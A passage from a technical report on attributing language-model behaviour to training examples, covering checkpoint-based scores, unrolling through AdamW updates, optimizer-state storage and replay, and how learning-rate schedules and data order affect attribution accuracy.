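A series of weights checkpoints can support a fairly detailed analysis without any optimizer states. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, leave aside any particular test example and ask how far each training example moved the model toward the weights it ended up with. Let $S_t = \|\theta_T - \theta_t\|^2$ be the squared distance to the final weights and $\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ the update at step $t$. The contribution of a batch is the reduction in that distance:

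$$\text{Cont}(B_t) = S_t - S_{t+1} = 2\,\Delta_t \cdot (\theta_T - \theta_t) - \|\Delta_t\|^2.$$

In the one-weight model, the weight went from 0 to 1.0, 2.0 and finally 1.6, so its squared distance from the final value fell from 2.56 to 0.36, 0.16 and 0. The contributions are the drops at each step, which are 2.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.16 for C. C's value is positive even though C raised the test loss, because the measure counts any movement toward the end point, whether or not it improved the model. The measure is useful for comparing kinds of text across a whole run, but it cannot explain why a model repeats a particular false claim.

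To divide a batch's contribution among its examples, Nishida and colleagues assume plain SGD, under which example $z$ accounts for the part $\Delta_{t,z} = -\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ of the update. The exact value for one example is then

$$\text{Cont}(z) = 2\,\Delta_{t,z} \cdot (\theta_T - \theta_t) - \Delta_{t,z} \cdot \Delta_t.$$

This needs the weights at every step. If the only checkpoints near step $t$ are at steps $c$ and $c'$ on either side of it, they compute the example's gradient at $\theta_c$ and use

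$$\text{Cont}(z) \approx 2\,\Delta_{c,z} \cdot (\theta_T - \theta_c) - \Delta_{c,z} \cdot (\theta_{c'} - \theta_c).$$

The last term replaces a single update with the movement over as many as 1,000 steps, but the approximation is reasonable as long as the weights and gradients do not change much between checkpoints. The right-hand side equals $2\,\Delta_{c,z} \cdot \big(\theta_T - \tfrac12(\theta_c + \theta_{c'})\big)$, so the score measures how well the example's push lines up with the direction from the middle of the interval to the final weights. The exact formula has the same form, with the middle of one step in place of the middle of the interval.

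Nishida and colleagues applied this to 18 training runs. Six were Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. The other 12 came from PolyPythias, a set of repeat runs of the smaller Pythia models with different seeds. For each interval between checkpoints, they sampled 1,000 of the sequences the model had trained on during that interval.

In the 1.4-billion-weight model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. The share of examples that pushed the model away from its final weights stayed around 0–1% for most of the first 70,000 steps and reached 8–10% near the end. Literature did relatively well early in training, and science and computing did better later. The timing varied with model size, and the makeup of the top 5% did not shift in the same direction across all six sizes.

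To check the approximation, researchers retrained three intervals of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and saved the weights from every step. They then compared the approximate and exact contributions of 100 examples per step.

| Interval | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

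The weights move furthest between checkpoints early in the run, and the approximation is least accurate there. A developer with a fixed storage budget would probably do better saving checkpoints more often near the start than spacing them evenly.

The "exact" value in these correlations also assumes plain SGD, although the models were trained with an Adam-type optimizer. The test therefore measures the error from having weights only every 1,000 steps, but not the error from ignoring the optimizer. It covers only the smallest model.

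The scores also depend on the end point. When Nishida and colleagues measured movement toward step 140,000 instead of step 143,000, the ranking of examples barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.997. With step 30,000 as the target, the correlation with the original ranking was −0.55. Four of the five intervals in this test came after step 30,000, so moving toward it meant going back, which helps explain the negative correlation.

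Nishida and colleagues computed their scores from the weight checkpoints (including the last), the learning rates, and the record of which sequences fell in each interval, without using optimizer states. Checking the approximation requires more, because rerunning an interval faithfully takes its batches in order and a full state to start from. The paper does not say what optimizer state the reruns began with. The study excluded seed 2 of the PolyPythias because the released files lacked its data indices.

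### Unrolling from a saved state

MAGIC needs more than weight checkpoints because it differentiates through the real updates. Its near-perfect scores came from fine-tuning, and Lee and colleagues tested whether it scores as well when a model trains from scratch. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million weights on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic appeared as worked examples, bare facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal instructions and code. Some problems required multiplying and then adding. The 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, which none of the training problems did. They used Bergson to score each 512-token block of training text by its effect on the loss on the test problems.

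Over the whole run of an 86M-parameter model, MAGIC gave nearly 45% of the blocks infinite or undefined scores. The gradient it carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% at each of 30,518 steps, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, while the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

Lee and colleagues then capped the gradient as it was propagated backward, which left the trained model unchanged. Every score was now finite, but the scores hardly predicted the results of retraining, with an LDS of 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With only 12 retraining runs per seed, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and the test could have missed a modest real correlation. Increasing the optimizer's smoothing constant didn't solve the problem either, because the model no longer learned arithmetic at the larger values they tried.

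Short windows worked much better. For the 152M model, Lee and colleagues chose four checkpoints from the period when the model was learning to solve the test problems. They trained for 100 more steps from each checkpoint and attributed the resulting loss to the blocks used in those steps. They then reran each window 48 times, leaving out a different random 1% of the blocks each time.

| Checkpoint at the start of the window | Test problems solved at that point | Median LDS |
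|---|---|---|
| Step 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Step 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| Step 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Step 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

For comparison, they multiplied each block's gradient by the test gradient at the starting checkpoint, without unrolling. This reached only 0.21 and 0.13 on two windows at the same model size. They also planned to test SOURCE, which spreads a few checkpoints over the whole run, but it exceeded a 24-hour limit while processing its first segment. So there is still no evidence on whether such a method would have beaten full unrolling.

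The windows have to be short. At 86M, with 256 blocks per batch, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. This fits the finding by Deng and colleagues that errors build up over the remaining steps. The LDS was also low, at 0.08, with 64 blocks per batch, but smaller batches meant more steps for the same amount of text, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

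The 152M result is limited because its windows were new continuations, trained on text the model had not yet seen, with 512 blocks per batch instead of the original run's 64. Nobody has yet shown the same accuracy for the 100 steps that a model took next in its original run. Large pretraining runs do use large batches (1,024 sequences in Pythia's case), which is encouraging, but they differ from these experiments in many other ways.

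Standard AdamW gave infinite or undefined scores at 86M until Lee and colleagues added a constant of $10^{-6}$ inside the square root. Someone replaying a released run that used standard AdamW would probably have to add the constant too, and the replay would then differ slightly from the original run.

Attribution over a window is also more limited than attribution over the whole run. It estimates how each block affected the model at the end of the window, and later training may strengthen or erase that effect. The estimate applies directly to the finished model only if the window ends at the last step.

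The scores are specific to one training run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or smoothing constant, and the rank correlations between the scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Scores from different seeds correlated just as weakly, at 0.00 to 0.08. Such scores can still predict retraining very well within their own window, so the rankings aren't simply noise.

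Patterns across whole formats were more stable. Worked examples and bare facts were overrepresented in both the most helpful 5% and the most harmful 5% of blocks across runs. A study of what kinds of text matter could therefore reasonably use a similar model trained by someone else, but a claim about one document's effect on one model needs that model's own records.

Developers should therefore publish full training states at intervals, together with the batches that followed each one. An analyst could then restart at a saved state, replay the next 100 steps and attribute over them, which is the closest available match to the conditions where unrolling has worked. Without the batches, the analyst could continue training on other text, but the result would describe steps that were not part of the original run. If the optimizer state is missing, AdamW's averages restart from zero, and the first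 updates of the replay will differ from the original ones.

### The size of a full state

Rajbhandari and colleagues count the memory that mixed-precision Adam uses for each weight. The 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes, and the 32-bit copy and the two running averages take 4 bytes each, for a total of 14. The gradient takes another 2 bytes during training but doesn't need to be saved, because the next step computes a new one. The random number state, schedule position and data position take negligible space.

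Amber, the model that Liu and colleagues describe in *LLM360*, is a convenient size for a worked example. It has 6.7 billion weights, usually rounded to 7 billion, and its developers divided its training data into 360 chunks. A copy saved after each chunk would take up the following space:

| Contents of each copy | Bytes per weight | One copy | 360 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 13.4 GB | 4.8 TB |
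| 32-bit weights and both averages | 12 | 80.4 GB | 28.9 TB |
| The same, plus the 16-bit weights | 14 | 93.8 GB | 33.8 TB |

The 12-byte version loses nothing, because rounding the 32-bit weights gives the 16-bit ones again. A developer can reduce the size further by training with compressed optimizer states. In *FlashOptim*, Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reduce the total to 5 bytes per weight this way and found no measurable loss of model quality. For a model of Amber's size, 360 full states would then take about 12 TB. The developer must choose this before training, because compressing the states of an ordinary run afterwards would round them, and a replay would no longer start from the same numbers.

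BLOOM can be used to check the 14-byte rule. It has 176 billion weights, so one full state should take about 2.46 TB. The *bloom-optimizer-states* repository from BigScience, the research collaboration that built the model, contains a single step, 95,000, and takes up 2.51 TB, a little over 14 bytes per weight. During training, BigScience (2022) reported 329GB for the weights alone and 2.3TB for a full checkpoint. These figures roughly match 2 and 14 bytes per weight if they are in binary units, which are 7–10% larger at this scale.

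If the repository contained only optimizer states, as its name suggests, the check would fail. In *Update README.md*, a discussion of BLOOM's documentation, ybelkada assumed it held only those states until another contributor pointed out that it also held the full weights. One participant had not dared to download 2.3TB to find out. A clear list of contents would let people check without downloading files this large.

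### Storing states or recomputing them

Full unrolling passes through every state in reverse order. Amber's batches contained 2,240 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so its 1,259 billion tokens took about 274,000 steps. Storing the full state at every step would take nearly 26 petabytes.

If training is deterministic, developers can store only some states and recompute the rest by replay. In a simple example from Engstrom and colleagues, saving every other state halves the storage but requires extra updates equal to half a training run.

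REPLAY extends the idea. It divides the run into $k$ segments and trains once, saving only the state at the start of each segment. It then reruns the last segment, dividing it in the same way, and repeats this on the last piece until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. After processing these in reverse order, it deletes them and moves to the preceding stretch. REPLAY holds roughly $k \log_k T$ states at a time and uses about as much computation as $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, so a larger $k$ means more storage and less recomputing.

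Bergson offers both this scheme and its own square-root variant. The table below roughly compares the options for a run of Amber's length at 14 bytes per weight. The square-root row ignores constant factors, which Quirke and colleagues do not give.

| Scheme | States held at a time | Storage | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every state | 274,000 | 26 PB | 1 run |
| Bergson's square-root scheme | About 520 | 49 TB | A fixed multiple of 1 run |
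| REPLAY with $k = 2$ | About 36 | 3.4 TB | About 19 runs |

An outsider can likewise use published full states as starting points for recomputing. If 360 of them were evenly spaced through Amber's run, every step would be within about 760 steps of an earlier saved state. Liu and colleagues report training at 582,400 tokens per second on 224 A100 graphics processors. At that speed, rerunning a whole interval would take 1.7 hours, or about 370 processor-hours, compared with about 134,000 for the full run.

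A 100-step window that begins at a saved state takes even less compute. Training for those steps would take about 13 minutes on the same hardware, or 49 processor-hours. If MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training, as Ilyas and Engstrom estimate, attributing one test example would take about 150 to 250 processor-hours. It would take more in the full 32-bit arithmetic that Lee and colleagues used for their windows, but many university groups could still run it.

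Since a window needs only one full state, a developer who can't host 34 TB could reasonably release weights at all 360 checkpoints and full states at only 20 of them, which would take about 6.7 TB. The weights would support TracIn, SOURCE and the analysis by Nishida and colleagues, and windows could start at any of the 20 full states without extra work. Reaching a step far from these would mean replaying training from an earlier full state, which would take up to 30 hours on Amber's hardware. An analyst could catch any divergence early by comparing the replay with each weights checkpoint along the way.

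## Optimizer states and the learning-rate schedule

Under plain SGD, an example's gradient shows which way the example pushed the weights. AdamW rescales that push separately for each weight and spreads it over later steps, using averages that depend on earlier batches. TracIn, SGD-influence and data value embeddings assume SGD, so an analyst who applies them to an AdamW model is analyzing different updates from the ones made in training.

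### How AdamW changes an example's effect

AdamW divides the update of each weight by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, roughly the recent size of that weight's gradients. Suppose a model has two weights, with $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ equal to 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and the test example's gradient is (1, 1). The table shows scores for two training examples, computed as the dot product of their gradients with the test gradient. The scores omit the learning rate, which multiplies both equally.

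| Example | Gradient | Score under SGD | Gradient after scaling | Score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 0.1) | 3.1 | (0.3, 1) | 1.3 |
| Q | (1, 0.2) | 1.2 | (0.1, 2) | 2.1 |

P ranks first on raw gradients because its first entry is large, but AdamW barely changes the corresponding weight, so Q ranks first after scaling. Without $\hat v_t$, an analyst cannot tell that the ranking should flip.

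The average $m$ delays the effect of each example. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a tenth of an example's gradient enters the update at its own step, 9% at the next step, and about 65% in total over ten steps. An example in the last batch of a run contributes only a tenth of its gradient.

The example's gradient also enters $v$, where it changes the size of later updates to the same weights. The effect depends on the rest of the batch, because AdamW squares the batch's combined gradient. If the other gradients for a weight add up to 3, an example with a gradient of 1 raises the square from 9 to 16. If they add up to −1, the same example lowers it from 1 to 0.

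*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* measures the error this causes within a single run. Scores computed as if the optimizer were SGD had a correlation of 0.843 with the true effects of examples on one Adam step, against 0.999 for scores computed for Adam. The gap was much larger in a retrieval test on DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million weights. Each query was based on a training passage, and the test measured how highly each method ranked that passage among about 1,000 others. When the query copied part of the passage, its average rank was 3.4 with the Adam version and 166 with the SGD version. When the query only shared a topic with the passage, the ranks were 69 and 233.

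The same paper reports a correlation of just 0.058 between examples' values under SGD training and under Adam training. This figure is less relevant here because it compares two different models. It shows that an example's value depends on the optimizer but doesn't measure the error from applying an SGD formula to an Adam run.

### Three classes of error

Deng and colleagues studied the error over whole runs, and sorted its causes into three classes:

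- Config-level error arises when the formula does not match the training procedure, for example in its optimizer, batches, data order or learning-rate schedule.
- Algorithm-level error comes from approximations, mainly from treating the effect of removing an example as linear.
- System-level error is the small rounding and hardware error described earlier.

The paper that proposes AdamW-influence describes most config-level errors as easy to fix, because an analyst can replay the batches and learning rates from the training log. Outsiders can do this only if the developer published the log. The mismatch between SGD formulas and AdamW training was harder to fix, and AdamW-influence is the paper's solution.

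SGD-influence starts with the gap in the weights that removing an example would open. That shortcut fails for AdamW because the example also changes both running averages. AdamW-influence therefore makes the change one stage earlier, in the gradient. If example $z^*$ was in the batch at step $t_s$, it replaces the batch gradient $g_{t_s}$ with

$$g_{t_s}(\alpha) = g_{t_s} - \alpha\, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_s}, z^*),$$

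where $\alpha = 0$ gives the original run and $\alpha = 1$ removes the example. Write a dot over a quantity for its rate of change as $\alpha$ starts to rise from 0. At step $t_s$ the gradient's rate of change is $\dot g_{t_s} = -\nabla \ell(\theta_{t_s}, z^*)$. At later steps the gradient changes only because the weights have changed, so $\dot g_t = H_t \dot\theta_t$. The change passes through both averages and into the next weights, with all products taken weight by weight:

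$$\dot m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, \dot g_t + \beta_1 \dot m_{t-1}, \qquad \dot v_t = 2(1-\beta_2)\, g_t\, \dot g_t + \beta_2 \dot v_{t-1}$$

$$\dot\theta_{t+1} = \dot\theta_t - \eta_t \left( \lambda\, \dot\theta_t + \frac{\dot{\hat m}_t}{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\hat v_t}} - \frac{\hat m_t\, \dot{\hat v}_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\hat v_t})^2} \right)$$

The first fraction is the example's effect through momentum, and the second is its effect through the denominator. The score is the dot product of $\dot\theta_T$ with the test gradient at the final weights. Like SGD-influence, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, and it approximates $H_t$ as data value embeddings do. It takes about three times the memory and compute of the SGD version because it tracks three quantities per weight instead of one.

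The calculation needs the gradients of the examples in each batch, $m_t$ and $v_t$ at every step, the learning rates, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu and colleagues note that the optimizer state must come from the step that used the example. They also point out that the calculation cannot use random projection, the usual way of compressing gradients, because projection mixes the weights together and AdamW scales each one separately. Their library keeps a random subset of the weights instead.

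### Accuracy against retraining

To test the method, Deng and colleagues chose 50 training examples at random for each language model and 200 for each image classifier, then retrained with each example left out of one step. The table gives the rank correlations between the resulting changes in test loss and the scores. "SGD-influence" here means the efficient version from the work on data value embeddings. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and Alpaca is a set of instructions with answers.

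| Model and data | Steps | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 78 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 78 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 48 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
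| | | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 64 | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

For the two language models, following AdamW instead of SGD roughly doubles the correlation. This is the best available estimate of the effect of missing optimizer states, since an analyst with the weights, batches and learning rates but no states would have to use the SGD version. The improvement is less consistent for the image classifiers. The largest relative gain, from 0.015 to 0.090, comes from a setting where neither method is of much use.

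Deng and colleagues also ran the reverse test, with models trained by SGD. The SGD version was far better, scoring 0.707 against 0.047 for AdamW-influence on the simple network with a learning rate of $10^{-3}$. The gain in the main table therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, and AdamW-influence has no general advantage.

Liu and colleagues later tested AdamW-influence on GPT-2, trained for 16 steps at a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. AdamW-influence scored 0.845, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC, which differentiates the same updates exactly. Approximating the curvature does not seem to reduce accuracy over so short a run. They also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B, where keeping 8,192 weights per layer instead of 512 improved accuracy but took two to three times as long.

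### Learning rate and remaining steps

Correlations fall as the learning rate rises, even when the formula matches the optimizer. The method uses a linear approximation of each update, which becomes less accurate as the step gets larger. The errors then add up over the remaining steps. GPT-2 results on longer text blocks show the combined effect of learning rate and run length. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, doubling both the data and the number of steps (from 48 to 96) lowered the correlation only from 0.810 to 0.785. At $10^{-4}$, the same change lowered it from 0.672 to 0.327.

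A linear estimate of an example's effect can fail, as an extreme case shows. Suppose the first batch of a run contains only one example. AdamW's first update is about the same size whatever the gradient's size, so weakening the example's gradient slightly has almost no immediate effect, and the linear estimate is close to zero. But removing the example completely would eliminate the update and leave the weights where they were. The problem is milder in real batches, which contain many examples.

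Deng and colleagues found that, in the image classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when few steps remained, at all three learning rates they compared. The share of the SGD version's error caused by the wrong optimizer grew towards the end of the run and at lower learning rates. Optimizer states are therefore most useful in short windows, where unrolling already works best. The same pattern appeared when they used scores to choose training data, where looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 steps at $10^{-3}$ and 25 steps at $10^{-4}$.

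The error for each example can also be estimated without retraining. In the image classifiers, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error. An analyst could use it to decide which scores to distrust, but it too requires $\hat v_t$ at every step.

These results do not establish how accurate the method would be for pretraining, because every run lasted fewer than 100 steps and the highest correlations come from learning rates so low that the models hardly changed. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where the simple network reached 0.948, 78 AdamW steps can move a weight by only about 0.00008. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their largest model had about one billion weights, that they did not cover reinforcement learning or diffusion models, and that it remains open whether their error analysis extends to methods such as MAGIC.

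### Rebuilding missing states

Both of the optimizer's averages start at zero, so replaying training from the initial weights can in principle regenerate any optimizer state. This takes a lot of compute for a large model, so it would be useful to start from a later weights checkpoint instead.

The averages at that checkpoint are unknown, but their weight in the current averages shrinks with every step. After $k$ steps, this weight is $\beta_1^k$ for the first average and $\beta_2^k$ for the second. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it falls to 0.5% after 50 steps. The second average's starting value fades more slowly. Its weight is 0.6% after 100 steps with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, and 37% after 1,000 steps with $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

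A restart is riskier than these figures suggest. While the averages are wrong, the updates are wrong too, so the weights leave their original path and all later gradients are computed along the new one. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) notes that disturbing the averages can change the model even when the weights start out identical.

The step counter also matters, because AdamW uses it to correct for averages that started at zero. If someone restarts late in a run with zero averages but keeps the old counter, AdamW applies almost no correction. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first update is then about 3.2 times the learning rate, and if the gradient stayed constant, the updates would reach 6.6 times the learning rate by the twelfth step. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) describes this problem in models that add connections late in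 training. The new weights start with zero averages, and the training loss jumps. Resetting the counter along with the averages avoids the oversized steps, but the updates still differ from those in the original run.

Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, measured how restarts affect a GPT-2-style model. The work concerns satellites that lose power on a schedule and what training should save at each interruption. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) after 1,500 AdamW steps with repeated interruptions.

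| What the run kept at each interruption | Frequent short gaps | Long gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and both averages | 24.863 | 24.863 |
| The same, but with the first average shrunk | 24.978 | 24.889 |
| Weights and a shrunken first average | 25.450 | 25.211 |
| Weights only | 25.609 | 25.211 |

Restoring everything gave the same result as an uninterrupted run. The second average seems to matter more than the first, but the runs that lost it also had a short learning-rate warmup after each gap, which may explain part of the difference. Keeping a shrunken first average recovered about 21% of the loss from short gaps, but one of the five seeds did worse with it. This repair also requires a saved copy of the first average, so it would not help someone who has only the weights.

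The first and last rows for short gaps differ by about 0.03 in loss. That hardly matters to someone who wants a usable model, but it is large for attribution, because removing one example usually changes the loss by much less.

Two other studies found that optimizer states had little effect on the final outcome. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) moved networks to a new task with either their old Adam averages or fresh ones. The networks took different paths, but by 500 updates the contrasts under study were close to zero in both cases. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combined weights from two runs, then continued training with averages from either run or with none. The choice of averages had only a secondary effect on the outcome. These results are reassuring about what a network ends up learning,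 but trajectory-specific scores describe the path it takes. Lee and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scores from windows that differed only in one training setting.

Saved weights contain some information about the optimizer. As Ding (2026), in *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, points out, rearranging the AdamW update gives

$$\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon} = -\frac{\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t}{\eta_t} - \lambda\, \theta_t.$$

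Two consecutive weight checkpoints, the learning rate and the weight decay therefore determine the ratio of the averages, apart from rounding, but not the averages themselves. A ratio of about 0.5 could come from $\hat m = 1$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = 2$, or from values a thousand times smaller. In the second case, a new example's gradient would move the weight a thousand times further.

Published checkpoints are rarely consecutive. Ding fits a smooth curve through checkpoints 250 to 1,000 steps apart and uses it to estimate the missing single steps. In a 70-million-weight model trained for the purpose, this recovered 92–94% of the growth in the weights that comes from updates pointing the same way as the weights themselves, compared with 41–51% for a straight line between checkpoints. Ding then applied the method to the published checkpoints of Pythia-70M. The method is useful for studying how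 weights grow, but attribution needs the separate scaling of each weight, which can't be recovered from this total over many weights.

If the batches are public, an analyst could start at the checkpoint before the one of interest with the optimizer's averages set to zero, train on the original batches up to the later checkpoint, then replace the weights with the saved ones. If the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and $\beta_2$ is 0.95, the unknown starting values of the averages will have a negligible effect by then. The remaining error comes from computing gradients on a slightly different training path. This should be more accurate than starting from zero at the later checkpoint, but the analyst would have to test it on a run with known optimizer states before relying on it.

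### What the learning-rate schedule does

The learning rate is a single number per step, and every trajectory-based method in the earlier comparison can use it. Checkpoint TracIn uses it to weight each checkpoint. The table below gives the dot products of two training examples, R and S, with a test example at three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.0006 | 5 | 1 |
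| Middle | 0.0003 | 2 | 3 |
| Late | 0.00006 | 1 | 8 |

The TracIn score of R is $0.0006 \times 5 + 0.0003 \times 2 + 0.00006 \times 1 = 0.00366$. The score of S is $0.0006 \times 1 + 0.0003 \times 3 + 0.00006 \times 8 = 0.00198$, so R ranks first. Without the learning rates, an analyst would have to add the dot products directly, which gives 8 for R and 12 for S and reverses the order. The largest dot product, 8 for S, comes from the late checkpoint, when the training steps were very small.

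In SGD-influence, the learning rate scales the example's contribution to the update and sets how quickly each later step shrinks the parameter difference that removing the example would cause. In SOURCE, the fraction of that difference that survives a training segment is $e^{-\bar\eta K h}$ in a direction with curvature $h$, where $\bar\eta$ is the segment's average learning rate and $K$ is its number of steps. If the exponent is −2, 14% survives, but an analyst who assumed half the true learning rate would calculate 37%.

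The learning-rate schedule cannot replace the gradients. Nishida and colleagues found no simple relationship between the learning rate and how far examples moved a Pythia model toward its final weights. Late in training, more examples pushed the model away from those weights while the learning rate was falling smoothly.

A formula in a configuration file describes the planned schedule, which may differ from the one the run followed. Suppose the file describes a cosine curve that falls to 10% of the peak over 100,000 steps. If the run instead followed a 120,000-step curve and stopped at 100,000, the last learning rate was 16% of the peak, and every earlier value after warmup was also higher than the file implies. Developers also change the learning rate by hand. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, reports that the team behind the OPT language model responded to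 instabilities by lowering the learning rate before restarting.

Final accuracy may not reveal that the learning-rate schedule differed from the intended one. In one of Mitra's experiments, an image classifier's schedule kept advancing while training was paused, so the learning rate was too low each time training resumed. Accuracy fell from 87.34% to 87.01%, a drop about the size of the variation between seeds.

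Warmup needs the same care. Deng and colleagues set a warmup of 100 steps for their Llama runs, but 512 examples in batches of 8 make only 64 steps. With those settings, the learning rate never rose above about 64% of its listed value, so using the listed value throughout would overstate the size of every update.

### Weight decay, batch size and gradient clipping

Weight decay shrinks both the weights and the gap left by a removed example, multiplying the gap by $1 - \eta_t\lambda$ at each step. Over 100 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\lambda = 0.1$, this removes only 0.3% of the gap. Over 100,000 steps at the same learning rate, decay alone would leave 5%. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it would leave 74%, so recording the wrong $\lambda$ can badly distort the estimated influence of early examples. Many training programs also exempt some weights from decay, and the record should list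 those weights.

Batch size sets each example's share of the average gradient, so an example in a batch of 1,024 gets half the weight of one in a batch of 512. Changing the batch size during a run also disturbs AdamW. *COPUS* describes runs in which the learning rate rose with the batch size while $v$ still reflected the gradients from before the change. The steps were too large until $v$ adjusted, and the loss briefly jumped. An analyst who assumed one batch size throughout would get both the examples' weights and the optimizer states wrong.

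Gradient clipping limits the size of an update by multiplying the batch gradient by $c / \|g_t\|$ whenever its length $\|g_t\|$ exceeds a threshold $c$. With a threshold of 1 and a length of 4, every example's gradient enters the running averages at a quarter of its original size. Removing one example also changes the length, which changes the scaling of all the others. An example whose gradient points the same way as the batch's can therefore have almost no effect on a clipped step, because without it the program would clip less.

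The Llama runs clipped gradients at a norm of 1.0, but the formulas for AdamW-influence have no term for clipping. This might partly explain why the correlations were lower for Llama than for GPT-2, although the two experiments differed in many other ways. A log of the gradient norm at each step shows which steps the program clipped, which an analyst can't determine from the threshold alone. The analyst can also use the log to check a replay.

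For a run of Amber's length, recording the learning rate, batch size and gradient length at every step would take about 3.3 megabytes, while a single full training state, including the optimizer state, takes at least 80 gigabytes.

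## The exact data order

Replaying a window, rebuilding an optimizer state and unrolling all require the batches that the model trained on, in their original order. A published corpus does not provide the batches or their order, because a run may use only part of the corpus, repeat some of it, and split a document into pieces that appear thousands of steps apart.

The order of the training data measurably affects the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI trained the last phase of OLMo 2 on the same 50 billion tokens in three different orders. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, generated text from one of these models and compared the text's probability under all three. In the median trial with 640 tokens of text, the true source stood out by a margin that chance would produce about 0.6% of the time for the one-billion-weight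 models and 0.1% for the seven-billion-weight ones. Results varied widely between trials, partly because there were only two other models to compare with.

### From a document to a batch

Training code usually turns documents into batches in five stages. The table shows what determines the result of each stage in two data loaders, one from NVIDIA's training library Megatron and one from the Allen Institute's library OLMo-core. GPT-NeoX, the library used to train Pythia, shares Megatron's data format. The details come from NVIDIA's *datasets package* and OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*.

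| Stage | Megatron | OLMo-core |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizing each document | `.bin` file of tokens, `.idx` file of document boundaries | `.npy` files of tokens |
| Joining documents end to end | Document index, shuffled with the seed | Order of documents within each file and of files in the path list; `source_permutation_seed` if the developer shuffled the files |
| Cutting the result into sequences | Sample index | `sequence_length`; leftover tokens at the end of a file drop out |
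| Shuffling the sequences | Shuffle index | `global_indices` file |
| Taking the next group for each step | Global batch size | Global batch size |

NVIDIA's documentation includes an example with sequences of 1,024 tokens. Document 8 has 1,536 tokens. The document index lists it more than once because the run goes through the data more than once, and two of its copies happen to come first. Sequence 0 contains the first 1,024 tokens of the first copy. Sequence 1 contains the remaining 512 tokens and the first 512 of the second copy, and sequence 2 contains the rest of the second copy. The shuffle index begins 4, 0, 2, 6, 1, 9, so with two sequences per batch, the model trains on sequences 4 and 0, then 2 and 6, then 1 and 9, which puts the end of the second copy one step before its beginning.

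Splitting documents and packing them into sequences makes it harder to measure what each document contributed. Most attribution formulas treat a whole sequence as one example, so a document has a separate score for each of its pieces, and each score may also cover parts of other documents. Unless the code blocks it, the model also reads the end of one document as context for the beginning of the next, so neighboring documents can affect the gradient. OLMo-core's `generate_doc_lengths` setting supplies the document lengths needed to block this.

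Other loaders pack whole documents into sequences, pad short ones, or interleave pieces of several documents. OLMo-core's packing loader by default truncates any document longer than a sequence and discards the rest, according to *data.numpy_dataset*. A search of the corpus would still find the discarded text, although the model never trained on it.

### Publishing a list or a recipe

A developer can publish the order as a list of the sequences in every batch. This takes little space, since each entry is a number of about four bytes. The model card *pythia-160m-seed1*, from Pythia's developer EleutherAI, points to index files for ten orders of the same corpus, which total 32.1 GB according to the dataset card *pile preshuffled seeds*. The list is unusable without the tokenized files it refers to, so a developer has to publish those as well. A developer can instead store the sequences themselves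 in training order, which takes about 600 GB for Pythia at two bytes per token.
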